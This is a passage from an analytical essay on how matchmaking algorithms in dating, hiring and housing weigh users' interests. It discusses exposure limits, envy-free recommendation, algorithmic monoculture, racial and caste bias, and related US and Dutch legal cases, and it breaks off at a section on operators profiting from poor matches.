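Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. They calculate that in a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth if the voter cares as much about the direct result of their own vote as about the group's decision. By the same logic, a job application that takes an evening is better evidence of the nurse's wishes than a swipe, though it still also reflects her chances of getting the job.

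*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. Suppose one person thinks a chatbot's answer deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. If the first person rates it 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4 but the median stays at 6, so exaggerating wouldn't help if the median were used. Using the median does little for a pair, where there are only two ratings and either person can refuse the match.

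More fundamentally, training a chatbot on pooled feedback requires settling the raters' disagreements, because they all get the same model, whereas a match binds only two people. If Ana likes night shifts and Ben hates them, the matchmaker doesn't need a single rating of night shifts that covers them both.

Some remedies that work for chatbots don't work for matching, because two users can each get the chatbot answer they like, but two nurses can't both have a hospital's only post. Conitzer and colleagues suggest one such remedy, which is to build several systems for groups that disagree. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies another, in which one system serves different users differently while doing well by many overlapping groups.

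All users of a matchmaker share its matching rule, so social choice applies directly to choosing that rule. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise the sum of utilities while limiting the harm to any person or group, and illustrates them with people's preferences about kidney allocation, among other things. In the three-by-three example, requiring that everyone get at least 2 excludes both extremes and leaves the compromise as the only stable matching. Users could vote on such a minimum, though the operator would first have to decide whether to give an equal say to each side or to each participant.

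### Whether a matchmaker should maximise anything

All these objectives assume that a matchmaker should aim for the best total outcome. A matchmaker could instead give people information and let them choose. The dating site Shi and Zhang studied worked roughly this way before the experiment. Users filtered profiles by details such as age and location, sorted them by distance or length of membership, and got no personal recommendations.

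The best argument for letting people choose for themselves is that they know their own utilities better than the operator does, and nobody has to put those utilities on a common scale. The nearest evidence is Fan and colleagues' simulated marriage market, in which agents who chose for themselves had slightly higher average welfare than under deferred acceptance. But they also left some blocking pairs. The welfare score also combines different agents' utilities, so it relies on the comparison that free choice was supposed to avoid. Decentralised search can also take many more proposals. An older method that Fan and colleagues tested needed about 31,500 to match 50 men and 50 women, while deferred acceptance needed 873.

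Whether informing people is enough depends on the market. No patient could find a three-way kidney swap among strangers by searching, so a kidney exchange programme has to choose between whole sets of swaps, and it needs an objective to choose by. Daters and job seekers can search for themselves, so an operator can use its predictions to help them without settling on one objective. It could show the nurse one list of the jobs she would like most and another of employers likely to answer, label both lists honestly, and keep the ordinary search.

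This lets the nurse weigh how much she wants a job against her chance of getting it, and that choice should be hers. But it doesn't protect the hospital, whose recruiters will have two hundred applications to read if every nurse works from the first list.

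## Sharing out attention among users

If all two hundred nurses apply to the hospital, they make things worse for its recruiters and for each other. Each extra application makes the others less likely to be read, while the clinic across town gets no replies to its advertisement. Users on the same side compete to be seen, so a matchmaker has to settle conflicts within each side as well as between the two.

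Exposure is how often, and how prominently, the matchmaker shows a user to the other side. It is scarce because a list has only one top place and people soon stop reading. Congestion is the waste that results when more people approach a user than that user can respond to. It can happen even when the system's predictions are accurate. Suppose a woman on a dating app logs in every day and likes most men back. She is a good prospect for almost every man, so a system that builds each man's list separately puts her near the top of almost all the lists. By evening she has received forty likes but has time to answer only three of them.

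### Discounting dates with busy people

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, studied this problem on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that more than 1.5 million people have joined. Men usually send the first like there. If the woman likes him back, the two can exchange messages, which the researchers call a "date" although nobody has met yet. CoupLink ranks women for each man mainly by a predicted dating rate:

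dating rate = p(he logs in) × p(he likes her) × p(she logs in) × p(she likes him back)

In a simulation with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, ranking by this rate produced three times as many dates as ranking by the man's interest alone. But this ranking gives the same weight to a woman's tenth date of the day as to another woman's first.

Sekiya and colleagues therefore count "effective dates". They assume that a woman with several new dates in a day picks one at random to pursue. If she has X other dates, a given man's chance of being the one is 1/(1 + X). Her dates come from many small, roughly independent chances, so X approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The average of 1/(1 + X) is then

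(1 − e^−m) / m

where m is the number of dates she can expect that day. Each expected date counts for this fraction of a full one.

If one woman expects five dates, the fraction is about 0.199, and her five dates amount to 0.99 effective dates. If five women expect one each, the fraction is 0.632 and the total is 3.16. This total is less than five because a woman who expects one date has a 37% chance of getting none.

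Multiplying the fraction by m gives 1 − e^−m, which is her chance of getting at least one date. The total of effective dates is therefore the expected number of women who get at least one date that day. This is a useful measure of how widely the dates are spread, but it doesn't measure how well they went.

### Deferred acceptance with a limit on exposure

Sekiya and colleagues limit a woman's predicted dates instead of the more obvious choice, the number of men's lists she can appear on. She never sees how many lists she is on, but the likes and dates that result tire her. In their version of deferred acceptance, men propose to women in order of dating rate, and each woman provisionally holds the best proposals until their dating rates add up to her limit.

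Both sides' rankings use the same dating rates, so a shortcut gives the same answer. The system sorts all pairs from the highest rate to the lowest and accepts each pair if the man's list has room and the woman is below her limit. With a limit of 1.5 dates a day, a woman whose rate is 0.05 with every man would appear on 30 lists, and one whose rate is 0.01 could appear on 150.

The simulation gave these daily results:

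| Method | Dates per man | Effective dates per man | Men with a date | Women with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoupLink's existing system | 0.1182 | 0.0584 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| At most 140 lists per woman | 0.1033 | 0.0605 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| At most 1.5 predicted dates per woman | 0.0928 | 0.0623 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

The limit on dates cut total dates by about a fifth but raised effective dates by 7%. It was ten times what the average woman could expect, so it affected only a few women. Tighter limits don't always help. In a smaller simulation, with 1,000 people on each side, a limit of 25 lists per woman produced no more effective dates than no limit, while a limit of 40 produced 5% more.

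### The CoupLink field experiment

For two weeks from 13 January 2026, CoupLink applied the limit of 1.5 predicted dates in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the existing system in Kansai and Tokai. Sekiya and colleagues compared how daily averages changed in Kanto and in the other two regions. They assigned whole regions because users in the same city compete for the same people, so changing the lists of half of them would also affect the other half.

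The predictions changed as the simulation had suggested, but the results for users' behavior over the following two weeks were less clear. The table shows the estimated effects, first for everyone and then without the top 0.1% of "receiver-days" (one woman on one day).

| Outcome | Everyone | Without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likes received per woman | +0.264 | +0.334 |
| Women's chance of a date | +0.003 | +0.005 |
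| Men's chance of a date | −0.001 | +0.002 |
| Dates per man | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Effective dates per man | +0.002 | +0.003 |
| Messages sent per woman | −0.004 | 0.000 |

With everyone included, women received more likes and messages fell slightly, but the effect on anyone's chance of a date was too small to distinguish from noise. Without the top 0.1%, effective dates and both sides' chances of a date rose, and messaging did not change. These gains are only suggestive because the experiment compared just two areas.

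Before the change, the top 0.1% of women received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto. They liked men back more readily than other women did, but were not unusually attractive or active. Once they had a date, they exchanged messages about a third as often as other women. Sekiya and colleagues conclude that these women were overloaded and that the new system moved attention to people who could use it.

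Leaving these women out helps to show who gained, but it can't show that the change was good overall, because they were the main losers when the system took attention away from them. Another possible explanation for their low rate of messaging is that some of them liked almost everyone back without meaning much by it. If so, CoupLink's main problem was that it predicted likes instead of conversations.

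### Envy over being recommended

Another approach is to ask whether users would rather have somebody else's exposure. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, adapt envy-freeness from the theory of fair division. A user envies another on the same side if they would expect more matches by taking that person's places on recommendation lists while keeping their own profile and tastes. Recommendations are envy-free if no user on either side envies another.

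Suppose two nurses, Eva and Finn, both want to work for an employer with several openings. The employer would certainly accept Eva if it read her profile, and would have a 90% chance of accepting Finn if it read his. Its recruiters always read the first profile on their list but read the second only half the time.

| Order of the list | Eva's expected matches | Finn's expected matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
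| Eva always first | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Each first half the time | 0.75 | 0.675 | 1.425 |

In the first row, Finn envies Eva because he would expect 0.9 matches in her place. The employer likes him only slightly less than Eva, but the fixed order leaves him with less than half her expected matches. Taking turns removes the envy and reduces matches by less than 2%. Eva still expects more matches than Finn, so envy-free recommendations need not give equal results. They can also be wasteful. For example, listing everyone in random order is always envy-free, but it gives top places to people who don't want the job.

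Tomita and Yokoyama compare a method that maximises expected matches with one that maximises Nash welfare. The Nash method adjusts the lists that one side sees to raise the product of the other side's expected matches, then swaps the sides and repeats until the lists stop changing. An intermediate method raises each user's expected matches to a power α before adding them up. With α = 0.5, going from one match to four counts the same as going from none to one. Setting α to 1 maximises matches, and values near 0 give results close to the Nash method's.

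They tested these methods on simulated users, on 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform, and on 551 participants in speed-dating events held from 2002 to 2004. Each cell in the table below gives the expected number of matches and the number of cases in which one user envies another.

| Data | Maximising matches | Maximising Nash welfare | Loss of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, unrelated tastes | 136.4 matches, 21 envious pairs | 136.0 matches, almost none | 0.3% |
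| Simulated, mostly shared tastes | 90.5 matches, 2,465 envious pairs | 79.6 matches, 2 envious pairs | 12% |
| Japanese dating platform | 111.4 matches, 765 envious pairs | 90.4 matches, 45 envious pairs | 19% |
| Speed dating | 160.0 matches, 8,460 envious pairs | 132.0 matches, 35 envious pairs | 18% |

Tomita and Yokoyama are generous in calling the Nash method's match numbers competitive, at least for the real data. On the Japanese platform, the match-maximising lists left the average user envying only about two others, and removing most of that envy reduced matches by almost a fifth. On the speed-dating data, the loss is larger when measured against the best method they tried there, which repeatedly pairs everyone off and adds each new partner to the lists. That method produced 180.5 matches with 1,754 envious pairs.

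The intermediate method looks more practical. With α = 0.2, it produced 148.6 matches on the speed-dating data and left 376 envious pairs. That is 96% fewer envious pairs and 7% fewer matches than the match-maximising version in the table.

These figures come from simulations with estimated preferences, and they count all matches as equally valuable. If a popular user can't use a tenth match, spreading matches more evenly loses less value than the table suggests.

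### How today's matches affect tomorrow's users

Users also compete with people who arrive later. Suppose a clinic needs one doctor for a day shift and another for a night shift. A doctor available today would be worth 10 points to the clinic on the day shift and 9 on the night shift. A second doctor, who will log in tomorrow, can work only days and would be worth 8. Giving the first doctor the day shift is the best match today, but it scores only 10 points and leaves the second without work. Giving the first doctor the night shift leaves the day shift open for the second, for a total of 17 points.

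Ikegami (2026), in *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms*, makes a related argument about whole markets. In Ikegami's model, doctors and short-term posts meet, and each side either accepts or keeps searching. Similar posts keep arriving, so the market doesn't shrink. But if the platform matches the best pairs quickly, the remaining users meet people they like less and who like them less. They may lower their standards, which can raise the match rate for a while even though their prospects are worse. Ikegami therefore proposes maximising what users can expect from continuing to search, and shows that this generally requires different recommendations from maximising the value of current matches.

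The evidence that this matters in practice is weak. Ikegami fitted the model to a Japanese platform for doctors' temporary shifts, with 1,132 doctors and 2,446 posts in December 2024. The redesigned recommendations made both sides better off in the model, but mainly because doctors saw more posts. When Ikegami kept the number of posts each doctor saw at its actual level, the redesign did no better than the existing market. Ikegami also assumes that two doctors hardly ever reach the same post at once, so the model can't show whether seeing more posts would overload the employers.

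Planning ahead may matter more on apps that show only a few profiles a day. In *Platform Design in Curated Dating Markets*, Rios and Torrico (2023) prove that choosing whatever looks best at the moment can, in the worst case, produce almost none of the possible matches. A method that also plans for the next day, when users see who has liked them, always achieves at least 63% of the highest possible expected number of matches over the two days.

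### When employers share a screening model

In hiring, attention can also become concentrated because employers use the same software, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. When twenty employers judge a nurse separately, she loses only one opportunity if one of them underrates her, but if they all use the same model, the same mistake can lose her all twenty.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first large-scale evidence from real decisions. It examines pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between late 2018 and 2022. The models recommended rejecting 42% of the applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at those.

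The models recommended rejection from every position for 10% of people who applied for four and 4% of people who applied for ten. Both rates are well above what independent decisions would produce. As a rough guide, if every position rejected 42% of applicants at random, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions, and about one in 6,000 from all ten.

The researchers also reran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but finding one of those models could take many attempts. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated people applying more widely to related jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

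We can't tell from these results how much of the pattern came from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compare it with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms and rejections looked independent. But those researchers deliberately made the applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that shared nothing. How pymetrics worked is better evidence of a problem. It reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect their applications for most of a year, and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

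The theory of matching markets complicates the complaint, because an employer with a vacancy still has to hire somebody. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares a market where all employers share one imperfect estimate of each applicant with one where every employer makes its own. Employers in both markets lower their bar until they fill their posts, so the same number of people are hired, but they are not the same people. With separate estimates, an applicant needs only one employer to rate them above the bar, so strong applicants almost always find a job if there are many employers. With a shared estimate, some strong applicants find no job and weaker ones are hired instead.

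Applicants as a group can still gain from the shared estimate. Anyone who scores high enough for one employer scores high enough for all of them, so in the model everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. People who can send many applications also lose their advantage, because more applications don't produce a better score. The first-choice result depends on applicants having unrelated tastes and employers being equally large, although Peng and Garg's simulations with more similar tastes gave broadly similar results.

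In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the claim that monoculture shuts more people out, because the number of jobs is fixed. If three people compete for two jobs, one of them goes without, however many algorithms the employers use. They take the loss of diverse information more seriously, but note that one system could combine several algorithms if that is feasible.

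Their argument works for a single round of hiring, but it leaves out how long people stay unemployed. Over ten months, if separate judgements leave a different person without work each month, ten people each lose a month's pay. If a shared score leaves the same person without work every time, that person loses ten months' pay, which is probably worse. One remedy, which Hedden and Raghavan attribute to Kathleen Creel, is for individual firms to randomise some of their screening decisions.

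Employers may have little reason to vary their software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated employers that screen applicants with language models. When employers used more varied models, fewer applicants were shut out by every employer. But employers did best with the latest models, which were the most accurate individually, although their mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. A shared score also creates congestion if employers all interview the same top applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that total welfare can improve greatly if employers account for this congestion when choosing whom to interview.

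### Who loses when attention is spread

Hiding a popular woman on CoupLink from some of the men who want to meet her, so that other women get more attention, is somewhat unfair. In the simulation, the limit on dates reduced men's daily chance of a date from 4.9% to 4.0%, and a man can lose an opportunity without ever finding out. But the system gives priority to the most promising pairs, so the men it leaves out are those with the lowest predicted chance of a date with her. They can still find her through CoupLink's ordinary search.

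The popular woman may lose more than effective dates suggest. That measure assumes she picks a date at random, so extra choice adds nothing for her. If she instead picks the best, and each date's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, one date is worth 50 on average and the best of five is worth 83. Going from five dates to one therefore loses her 33 points. Giving the other four dates to four women who had none adds 200 points, so the total rises by 167, but she is still worse off. Sekiya and colleagues did not ask the most popular women whether they liked the change.

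These losses are a good argument against equal exposure but a weak one against a loose limit. Rios and Torrico cite work by Celdir and colleagues finding that recommending popular people can increase matches as long as they don't become "out of reach". A limit at ten times the average leaves popular users with plenty of exposure, provided that others can't buy their way past it. Near-zero envy is much harder to justify if it reduces matches by a fifth, since most people join a dating app to meet someone, and they never see the list they are ranked on.

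Popular users could also help set their own limits. A woman who likes having more dates to choose from could ask for them, up to a maximum that protects other users, and one who can't keep up could ask for fewer. A hospital that can read forty applications could say so in its advertisement, and the site could stop recommending the vacancy after forty nurses had applied. Other nurses could still find it by searching, but they would know before spending an evening on an application that the hospital might not read it.

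## Preferences a matchmaker may refuse to serve

A limit on exposure helps people whom more popular users crowd out, but it doesn't settle what an operator should do when users pass someone over because of her race. Suppose Tom likes only white women on a dating app, a landlord accepts only white tenants, and a hospital's recruiters shortlist only white nurses. None of them has stated this preference, but each uses a matchmaker that learns from past choices. After a few months, nearly everyone it recommends to them is white.

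### How one user's preference reaches other users' lists

Some apps would let Tom ask for this openly, with a filter that hides everyone who isn't white. Both he and the operator would then know that the app was filtering by race. A learned preference is harder to notice. The system can pick it up without data on race, because names, neighbourhoods and schools often correlate with race. Tom may be unaware of the pattern, and if someone pointed it out, he might be embarrassed and want to change it.

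The system can also spread the preference to men who don't share it. Suppose 100 men open the app and each sees one profile, either Claire's or Amara's. Claire is white, Amara is Black, and they are otherwise equally appealing. Forty of the men never like Black women, but like Claire 20% of the time. The other sixty like each woman 20% of the time. Claire's average rate is therefore 20% and Amara's is 12%. If the app shows everyone the profile with the higher average, all 100 men see Claire. The forty men's prejudice alone would have reduced Amara's likes by two-fifths, but with this ranking she gets none, even from the sixty men who had nothing against her.

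### The argument for refusing

The case for refusing to serve such preferences has three premises:

1. Excluding people because of their race wrongs them.
2. An operator that serves the preference takes part in the exclusion.
3. The operator's design helps to shape the preference, so the operator can't treat it as something it merely found in its users.

Few people dispute the first premise for jobs and homes, but in dating, some object that it conflicts with intimate freedom. Nobody owes anybody a date, so Amara has no claim on Tom, and most of us would resent a company that inspected our reasons for being attracted to someone. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) notes that people of colour report less success on dating platforms, and sometimes harassment, but that others dismiss their complaints because they regard romantic preferences as beyond moral judgement.

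The objection is a much better defense of Tom than of the app. Amara joined the same service as Claire and may pay the same price. She can accept that Tom is free to ignore her and still complain that the app hides her from sixty men who wouldn't.

One objection to the second premise is that the system is accurately predicting that Tom won't like Amara, not endorsing his taste. Showing her to him anyway wastes a place on his list and a chance for someone else to see her. This is a fair point about Tom's own list, but ranking by the average makes the other sixty men's lists less accurate, since it treats them as if they shared his taste. In hiring, accuracy is no excuse, because a model that perfectly predicts which nurses a prejudiced recruiter will pick only automates the prejudice.

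The third premise has the least evidence. OkCupid's experiment with false match scores showed that a site's suggestions can change how long people keep talking, but it did not test race. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, observe that matrimonial websites in India have made caste a standard search field for families, which probably makes sorting people by caste seem more normal. But families married within their caste long before the internet. The argument for refusal doesn't need this premise in hiring and housing. The premise matters most in dating, where operators are most likely to say that they only reflect what users want.

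### Employers and their customers' prejudices

American employment law accepts the first two premises almost without exception. Brenda Chaney, a Black nursing assistant, worked at Plainfield Healthcare Center, a nursing home in Indiana. Her daily assignment sheet included the note "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants) for one resident. Chaney once found this resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague to help the resident up.

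In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), Plainfield argued that its residents had a legal right to choose who cared for them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected this argument. Under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, an employer can't justify treating workers differently by race by saying that its customers want it to. Sex can sometimes be a legitimate reason to treat workers differently, because people may not want to undress in front of someone of the opposite sex, but race never can.

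The court said that if the resident wanted to hire a white aide at her own expense, Indiana law might require the home to let that aide in. But the home could not organise its own staff around her wishes. Instead, it could have told residents about its non-discrimination policy before admitting them, tried to change their behaviour, or let any employee ask for protection from residents who harassed them.

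A staffing app could reproduce Plainfield's policy without anyone writing it down. If it assigns nurses partly by patients' ratings, and some patients rate Black nurses lower, it will offer those nurses fewer shifts. They would probably find discrimination harder to prove in court than Chaney did, because nobody gave an instruction about race.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, restated the rule in March 2025. Mondaq's *DOJ and EEOC Issue Guidance Regarding Unlawful DEI-Related Discrimination* quotes the commission as saying that acting on the prejudices of clients or co-workers is "just as unlawful" as acting on one's own. The guidance was aimed at corporate diversity programmes, so the rule also covers an employer that takes white workers off a project because a client wants a more diverse team.

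Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that Facebook's algorithm mainly showed job advertisements for "typically female professions" to women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are advisory, ruled in February 2025 that this was prohibited indirect discrimination. A woman who wants to be a mechanic has the same complaint as Amara, because she may never see the vacancy even if nothing she has done suggests she isn't interested.

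### Roommates and tenants

US housing law treats a flatmate very differently from a landlord. Two fair-housing groups sued the website Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. The site also asked what they wanted in a roommate on the same points, and used the answers to match them.

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided only whether Roommates.com was immune from a housing discrimination suit. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judges held that it protected the site's free-text comments box, but not its compulsory questions, the searches based on the answers or the matching. An operator that creates the categories and sorts people by them therefore can't use Section 230 to shift responsibility for the sorting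 to its users.

A lower court found that the roommate-matching site had broken the Fair Housing Act (FHA) and ordered it to stop, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012). The Act bans discrimination in selling or renting a "dwelling". The judges read "dwelling" as a separate home, which would "stop the FHA at the front door". They thought applying the Act to roommates would raise serious constitutional problems, because roommates see each other half-dressed and asleep, and choosing one is part of the freedom to form intimate relationships. For example, a woman may want to live with other women, and an Orthodox Jew may want a roommate who will keep the kitchen kosher.

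Because users could lawfully choose on these grounds, the site could lawfully help them. The judges also said that if the Act did cover roommates, the site would clearly have violated it. So in this area of law, a matchmaker's liability depends on whether its users may act on the preference themselves. The case was about sex, sexual orientation and children, and the judges' examples are more sympathetic than a demand for white roommates, but their reading of "dwelling" would seem to permit that demand too. Even so, a site has no duty to offer a racial filter just because it lawfully may.

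A landlord who lets a separate flat does not have this freedom, and screening software can disadvantage some groups even if the landlord isn't prejudiced. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, scores rental applicants for landlords. NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* describes a 2022 lawsuit alleging that the scores were disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers, a public subsidy for rent. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, public housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent, directly to the landlord. SafeRent's formula didn't count these payments, and landlords couldn't adjust the score.

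If that description is right, the accuracy objection supports the applicants here, because a score that leaves out who will pay three-quarters of the rent is probably a poor predictor of whether the rent will be paid.

SafeRent argued that it wasn't liable because landlords made the final decision, much as Workday did in Mobley's case. Fortune (2024) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million. For five years, it must leave its score, and any recommendation based on the score, out of reports on voucher holders. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court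 has decided whether the scores discriminated. The settlement also leaves landlords to assess voucher holders using their own judgement, which may be better or worse than the score.

### What Breeze asked, and what it could change

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, doesn't ask about ethnicity or let users filter by it, and its matching algorithm has no access to users' photos. The company still came to suspect that the algorithm was biased. In a survey, some users said they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity, and Breeze's own check suggested that the app probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. This matters more on Breeze than on most apps because users see only a handful of profiles a day and can't keep swiping until they reach people the algorithm ranked low.

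Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm, and the Institute replied in September 2023 that it had to. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain the reasoning in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*. Users are free to have ethnic preferences when they choose a date, but the app may not amplify those preferences. The algorithm didn't discriminate directly, because it had no data on ethnicity. But a neutral-looking rule discriminates indirectly if it puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Correcting that disadvantage would not count as positive discrimination, because it would only bring dark-skinned users closer to equal treatment.

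The decision is weaker than it looks, because the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without statistics and didn't decide whether the effect was illegal. Dutch law permits indirect discrimination that is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have passed this test if it had tried.

Breeze's assumption that many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity has better support. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite several American studies of online dating that found this pattern, and one by Potârcă and Mills that found it in Europe. Potârcă and Mills also found that dark-skinned people were more likely to state a preference for light-skinned people than for other groups outside their own. Even if every group favoured its own members equally, the smallest groups would get the fewest likes on a mostly light-skinned app.

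The Institute also left it unclear whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences as long as it doesn't amplify them. Three common measures of fairness give different answers for Claire and Amara:

- Demographic parity requires the app to show members of both groups equally often on average, so each woman gets 50 views.
- Equity makes views proportional to popularity, so Amara gets three for every five of Claire's. This treats the forty men's prejudice as if it were a fact about her merit.
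- Conditional demographic parity compares only people who are alike in some respect, such as how active they are. But if Amara rarely logs in because nobody ever likes her, the comparison hides the problem.

Breeze can't easily calculate any of these, so it mostly can't measure the disadvantage that the law requires it to remove. The EU's data-protection law generally bans processing data on ethnicity. It makes an exception for explicit consent, but the users who consent may not be typical. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias, under strict conditions, but dating apps aren't on the high-risk list.

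Breeze could still correct popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to promote popular items more than their popularity justifies. This would also remove whatever part of the ethnic gap the bias causes. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention an algorithm that gives priority to people with a low predicted chance of a match. Another proposal is to make every recommendation mutual. If the app must show Amara five men a day and must show her to each of them, she is sure to get five views a day. Neither method needs ethnicity data, but researchers have yet to show that either would reduce the ethnic gap on a dating app.

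Some remedies don't involve the algorithm. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims. It now lets couples choose another place. It could also advertise more to dark-skinned people, since part of the problem is that so few of them use the app.

Breeze's experience suggests that an app can have the problem even without an ethnicity filter. In 2018, Jevan Hutson and colleagues proposed that dating platforms could intervene in their filters, their matching algorithms, or their community policies and messages. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) tested changes to filters and to community policies and messages on simulated daters. Many of the changes had only limited effects, and the results depended on assumptions about the surrounding society. The simulation left out matching algorithms because they vary so much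 between platforms, so it can't show whether a change like Breeze's would work.

Removing a filter can also make it harder for people to find the partners they want. That may be good in Tom's case. But a Black woman on a mostly white app may use the same filter to find Black men, perhaps because she is tired of explaining herself on first dates. An operator could let users search for shared culture, language or religion without offering a filter that excludes a race, though some users would use those searches to exclude a race anyway.

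### Language models that rate matches by caste

A language model can attribute a prejudice to a user before it has any data on that user's choices. Naik and colleagues tested this with caste, the hereditary ranking that still governs most marriages in India. A 2012 survey found that only about 5% of marriages there were between castes. They took 100 men's and 100 women's profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, one for each combination of five castes and five income levels, leaving everything else unchanged.

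Five language models rated profiles of potential partners from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The models were prompted to answer as a 25-year-old of a given caste who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family". Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Scores generally fell as the distance between the castes grew, and fell further for Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom.

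When GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated the social acceptance of matches for a Brahmin man, it scored a woman from the next caste down about 2.7 points lower than a Brahmin woman, and a Dalit woman 3.3 points lower. Moving a woman from the highest income band to the lowest lowered her score by only about 0.3 points. For marital stability, income mattered more and caste mattered less. Ratings differed most by caste in Google's Gemini and hardly at all in the small Qwen model. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also rated Dalits lower.

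The ratings may be partly accurate. Many traditional families do object to marriages between castes, and the prompt asked for the view of someone from such a family. Naik and colleagues accept that the ratings don't show how the models would rate without that framing. But the imaginary user had also said they were open to love, and nobody had said they cared about caste. A conversational matchmaker that knows a user's caste and family background could also infer that the user cares about caste and never propose a Dalit, and the user would see only a friendly paragraph about someone else.

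An operator can reduce this risk by keeping caste out of the information the model receives unless the user raises it. Some risk would remain, since Indian surnames often indicate caste. It would also help to stop asking models how acceptable a match would be to other people. In GPT-5-nano's ratings, the penalty for caste distance was about twice as large for social acceptance as for marital stability.

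### Whether more exposure helps the people excluded

If the dating app corrects Amara's exposure, whether this helps her depends on which rule the app replaces and who then sees her. The table shows four rules applied to the same 100 men.

| Rule | Men who see Amara | of whom never like Black women | Amara's likes | Claire's likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the woman with the higher average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
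| Follow each man's own taste, with ties at random | 30 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Show each woman to 50 men at random | 50 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Show Amara to 50 men who might like her | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the app has been ranking by the average, correcting exposure clearly helps. Amara goes from no likes to six under either of the next two rules. But if the app already follows each man's own taste, equal exposure brings Amara no more likes, shows her to twenty men who are certain to reject her, and leaves Claire with four fewer likes.

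Those rejections might do some good if men change their minds when they see more Black women. But if a quarter of the twenty came to treat Amara like any other woman, she would gain only one like. How much the rejections hurt depends on the app. On one that reveals only mutual likes, she might never know about them, though she would notice if she kept liking men who never liked her back.

The last rule gives the two women equal exposure and likes without reducing the total. But it is uncomfortable because Tom gets exactly the all-white list he wanted. The app would also have to record Amara's race and work out which men are prejudiced, and European law would make that very difficult. Some women in Amara's position might prefer this rule, and others might find it insulting that the app sorts them by race for their own good.

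For a dating app, the change from the first rule to the second is the easiest to defend. It needs no data on race, and it takes nothing from the men, who like just as many women as before. Claire loses six likes, but she had them only because the app hid Amara from men who would have liked her just as much. The app can then show every user a few profiles that its predictions would have left out, so it doesn't treat Tom's past choices as permanent.

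The same reasoning would be wrong for jobs. If a job site sent Black nurses only to hospitals that it expected to welcome them, the nurses might get fewer rejections, but the site would be helping the other hospitals keep their staff white. Tom may turn Amara down for any reason, but a hospital may not reject a nurse because of her race. The site should show her the vacancy and leave race out of the ranking. If the hospital keeps rejecting Black nurses who are as well qualified as the people it hires, those rejections are evidence of discrimination.

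## When the operator profits from poor matches

A subscriber who finds a lasting partner stops paying, so an operator that charges by the month may earn more from people who keep looking. Many daters suspect that apps hold back good matches for this reason. Unlike the well-meaning operator that misreads the figures on Maya's swiping, this operator knows which match would be good and has a motive not to suggest it.

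### What a successful match costs the operator

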